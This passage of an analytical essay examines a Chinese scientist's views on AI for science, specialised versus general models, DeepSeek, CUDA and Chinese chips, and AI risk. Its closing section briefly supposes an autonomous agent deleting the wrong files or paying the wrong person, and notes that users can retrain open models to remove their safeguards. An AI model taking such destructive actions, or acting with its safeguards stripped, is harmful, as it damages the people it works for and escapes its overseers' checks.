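Li wanted chemists, biologists and engineers to build AI models of their own subjects, with AI specialists helping. He thought only people who knew a field could do most of that work.

Li expected the biggest gains in problems with too many possibilities to check. By the estimates he cited, there are about 10^60 candidate small-molecule drugs and perhaps 10^180 stable materials. He also gave the example of the board game Go, where adding one line in each direction to the usual 19×19 board creates 39 new points, each of which can be black, white or empty. That multiplies the number of arrangements by 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18, so a faster computer helps little if it tries them all. A program has to narrow the search to where good answers are likely to be, which Li called the real source of AI's "miracles".

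Two of his examples show how this can work. Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is so slow that they can only do it for small groups. The Deep Potential team, a Chinese-American collaboration, trained a neural network on such calculations and used it to estimate the forces in much larger groups. The team simulated 100 million atoms in 2020, and Jia Weile, who now works at Li's institute, raised that to 17 billion in 2022.

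The other example is Enlightenment 1, a processor that an AI program at the institute designed in 2022. The program generated four million logic gates in five hours. It used no neural network, because a processor design needs 99.99999999999% accuracy (thirteen nines), which neural networks can't guarantee. Instead, it built a branching diagram of the circuit, estimated the unknown parts and corrected them against example inputs and their correct outputs. The achievement was automating the design, since the finished chip performed about as well as an Intel 486 from 1991.

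Li also asked scientists to tolerate "black box" models for a time. He saw research as gradually turning black boxes into things people understand, and thought that for very complex problems the explanation might have to come later. He pointed out that AI weather models can forecast better than conventional simulations without containing any meteorological theory. This is good advice when results can be checked quickly and easily, as with tomorrow's weather, but it is riskier for something like a drug, whose side effects may take years to appear.

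His other main proposal was shared national research platforms with data, models, software and computing power, so that each laboratory wouldn't have to pay for its own. He also worried that science was splitting into ever smaller fields. By his count there were about 500 disciplines in 1900 and 5,000 in 2000, and Chinese universities were still adding more.

Li put more weight on technology and engineering in *The intelligent era calls for new research methods* (2024). He also told researchers to pay more attention to large science models, which are trained on scientific data, alongside large language models. That October, the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry both went to work connected with AI. In *2024年诺贝尔物理学奖和化学奖为何偏爱人工智能* (Why the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry favoured AI), Li (2024) denied that this was a sad day for the two older sciences. He thought the complexity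 of their remaining problems was forcing them and AI together.

Other Chinese researchers have adopted Li's terms. Zhu Pengfei and colleagues (2025), in *科学研究智能化转型* (The intelligent transformation of scientific research), use both "fifth paradigm" and "AI for research", and date the new period from 2023. The use of AI models in science spread more slowly. In January 2025, Sun, Hua and Xu (2025) described two new Chinese science models in Science and Technology Daily, one that reconstructs fossils and one that answers geography questions. But Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told them that universities, institutes and companies were not yet using such models widely.

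### Specialised or general models?

AlphaFold 2 is still the best argument for specialised models. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and by Li's count it has since predicted 214 million more. Li wrote that biologists could now trust AI predictions without waiting for an experiment. That goes a little too far, since AlphaFold marks some parts of its predictions as unreliable. Even so, AlphaFold has saved biologists a great deal of work.

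However, AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and Enlightenment 1 did not come from a neural network. Li's best cases are therefore better evidence for specialised methods than for large science models.

General-purpose models have done especially well in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By December 2026, AI had also solved famous open problems.

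General models are well suited to mathematics because a computer can check a proof line by line and most of what a mathematician needs to know is written down. Biology depends much more on measurements. A model that had read every biology paper would still have trouble predicting a protein's shape without training on known structures or using a program like AlphaFold.

Li's advice to favour large science models looks wrong for mathematics but better for laboratory science. Combining general and specialised models may work best, with a general model planning the research and calling on specialised ones. Li left room for this in 2023, when he called it a major open question whether language models could supply the background knowledge and common sense that science models lack.

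### Advice to industry, and DeepSeek

Li wanted Chinese companies to catch up quickly in large language models, because these were already more useful than the products of earlier AI booms. He told them to improve their algorithms, clean their data and put more work into fine-tuning. He thought that over the next twenty years China should develop general and specialised AI together, and use large models to cut costs in particular industries. He warned against a return to expert systems, older programs that applied hand-written rules in one narrow field.

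He also noticed that the leaders in AI were companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, where scientists and engineers worked together, not the best universities or national laboratories. He wanted China to concentrate its national strength on building such teams.

DeepSeek was such a team, but it didn't come from a national programme. The hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in 2023 and paid for it. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models on several tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

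Li thought the savings came from careful engineering. He granted that DeepSeek had not invented its main techniques from scratch, but said it had pushed published ideas further than anyone else. Each layer of V3 has 256 specialist parts, or "experts", and one shared part. A small routing network chooses a few of the specialists for each token. The model also compresses its record of the conversation, which by Li's figures cut memory use to 5–13% of what other large models needed.

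Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, estimated from its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken eighteen times as many. DeepSeek therefore used computing power efficiently, but training V3 still took about ten times as many operations as training GPT-3. Li accepted that computing power still mattered, and expected running the models to need more of it than training them.

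Li misdescribed DeepSeek's route to general AI. He wrote that OpenAI started with a general model and made specialised ones from it, while DeepSeek went from the specialised to the general by combining many small experts. The experts in V3 are parts of one model that train together on general text, not separate models for medicine or law, and the router may send neighbouring words to different experts. DeepSeek also made smaller models by training them on R1's answers, which is the route Li attributed to OpenAI.

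Li made a stronger argument about open models. He wrote that many companies avoided sending their data to a private AI service for fear of losing trade secrets. With DeepSeek, they could download the model and adapt it on their own machines, even without an internet connection. He predicted that whoever embraced open source would win the AI race.

Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but they have not overtaken the best closed ones. After DeepSeek V4 was released in 2026, the columnist Chen Jing wrote in Global Times that it ranked first among open models on several measures and nearly matched mainstream closed models.

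In 2025 Li advised against worrying about being a few months ahead or behind and said China should compete to find the right direction for research. By that standard China has done less well. It has become very good at building efficient models, but the outstanding mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from American laboratories, and there is little sign yet of the disruptive new kind of foundation model he called for in 2024.

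A lack of money may be one reason. Li cited figures that put American AI investment in 2023 at $67.2 billion, 8.7 times China's, and the fall in private AI investment in China at 44.2%. DeepSeek could ignore the shortage because it had a rich owner, but most Chinese start-ups could not. Li asked the government and investors to repair the funding system so that more companies like DeepSeek could appear.

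### CUDA and Chinese chips

Li's most specific proposal was for China to build a replacement for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. He made it in his February 2025 paper and in Study Times, a weekly newspaper of the Communist Party's school for senior officials. In *Tech war*, Jiang reported Li's view that Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon chips were comparable to Nvidia's in hardware, and that Nvidia's real strength was its software.

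An AI chip does thousands of simple calculations at once, so a program has to divide its work into pieces that can run in parallel. Nvidia's CUDA provides tools for writing such programs, along with ready-made routines that the company has tuned to each generation of its chips. Most AI researchers use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these routines for them, so they never write CUDA code.

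A company that wants to move to Huawei's chips can tell PyTorch to call Huawei's routines instead, and simple programs may then run with few changes. But the company has to rewrite any routines it wrote for Nvidia's chips. If Huawei's version of some operation is slow, the whole model may be slow. Engineers also have to make sure small rounding differences don't ruin a training run that lasts weeks. And because most developers use Nvidia's CUDA software, new techniques usually reach it first, which gives the next developer a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Li compared this to how Windows and Intel supported each other in personal computers.

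DeepSeek's work shows how hard it is to leave CUDA. The company wrote part of its code in PTX, a language one level closer to the chip. This made training faster, but PTX also belongs to Nvidia, so that code is even harder to move to other companies' chips. Li was right that DeepSeek had shaken CUDA's position but still depended on it.

China has made progress since. According to Chen, the technical report for DeepSeek V4 listed Huawei's Ascend chips for the first time alongside Nvidia's as hardware on which DeepSeek had tested the model. Eight Chinese chipmakers had V4 working on their products the day it was released. Chen concluded that China now had a complete chain from chips to applications.

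That conclusion is too generous. Getting a finished model to run on a chip is much easier than training one there, and most of the eight companies have their own software, so a developer who leaves CUDA still has no single platform to move to. DeepSeek said in its price list that a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited the service for V4's larger version. It expected to cut the price considerably once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers later in the year.

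Another Global Times article, *中国AI的当下与未来* (The present and future of Chinese AI), says Chinese chips are a generation behind foreign ones, which contradicts Li's claim that the hardware was comparable. It says Ascend chips and Huawei's software have widely replaced foreign products for running models in government and finance, but are good enough for only some training tasks. It gives training DeepSeek's R2 model as an example of a task they can handle. But the Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek ran into trouble training R2 on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's.

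Li was therefore right to call software a serious barrier, but China needs more and faster chips as well as a better CUDA.

### Other routes to general AI

Li's advice to explore alternatives to large models had plenty of support in China. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines Chinese scientists' public doubts that language models will lead to general AI. It finds research in China consistent with those doubts, and argues that other countries should take the alternative projects seriously. The paper begins with critics outside China who share these doubts.

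Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is one of the best-known Chinese sceptics. He compares AI that learns from huge amounts of data to a parrot, which repeats what it hears. He wants to build AI that is more like a crow, which can work out from a few observations that passing cars will crack nuts.

Li agreed with the sceptics that language models might be only a stage in AI's development. In 2025 he praised a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton for computers that store and process information in the same place, as a brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Li thought such efficiency was the right long-term aim. But he gave language models more credit than Zhu does. He believed they already had a form of intelligence, and he wanted China to catch up in developing them while it looked for something better.

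That has proved a sensible hedge. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to dismiss these models as parrots, and a country that had waited for a brain-inspired alternative would have missed them. But the proofs don't show whether the same methods can produce a machine that copes with the physical world as well as a person does.

### Risk and oversight

The 2023 essay spends only a few sentences on risk. Li complained that some people, mainly in government departments he thought, believed AI must be completely safe and trustworthy before anyone may use it. He argued that hallucinations and correct guesses come from the same process, so banning hallucinations would also destroy the models' new abilities. He wanted safety and development to advance together and expected people to remain involved in most uses of AI, but he did not say who should check the systems or how.

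China's regulators had already moved some way in this direction. Their draft rules of April 2023 required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, which took effect that August, required companies to take effective measures to make such content more accurate and reliable.

Li was right that demanding perfection would have stopped the technology, but he overstated the link between ability and error. Models guess partly because their training rewards definite answers, and developers can change what they reward. A model can learn to answer "I don't know" without losing its other abilities.

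Li's tolerance of mistakes also suits a chatbot better than an agent that acts on its own. A reader can catch a chatbot's false sentence before it does harm, but if an agent deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong person, the damage is done before anyone can check.

In his DeepSeek paper, Li accused the leading American AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of open models to get regulators to restrict those models. The companies do have a commercial interest in such rules. But a developer can't recall an open model after releasing it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

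Some of Li's colleagues were much more worried. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Li's essay, written a few months later, did not mention extinction.
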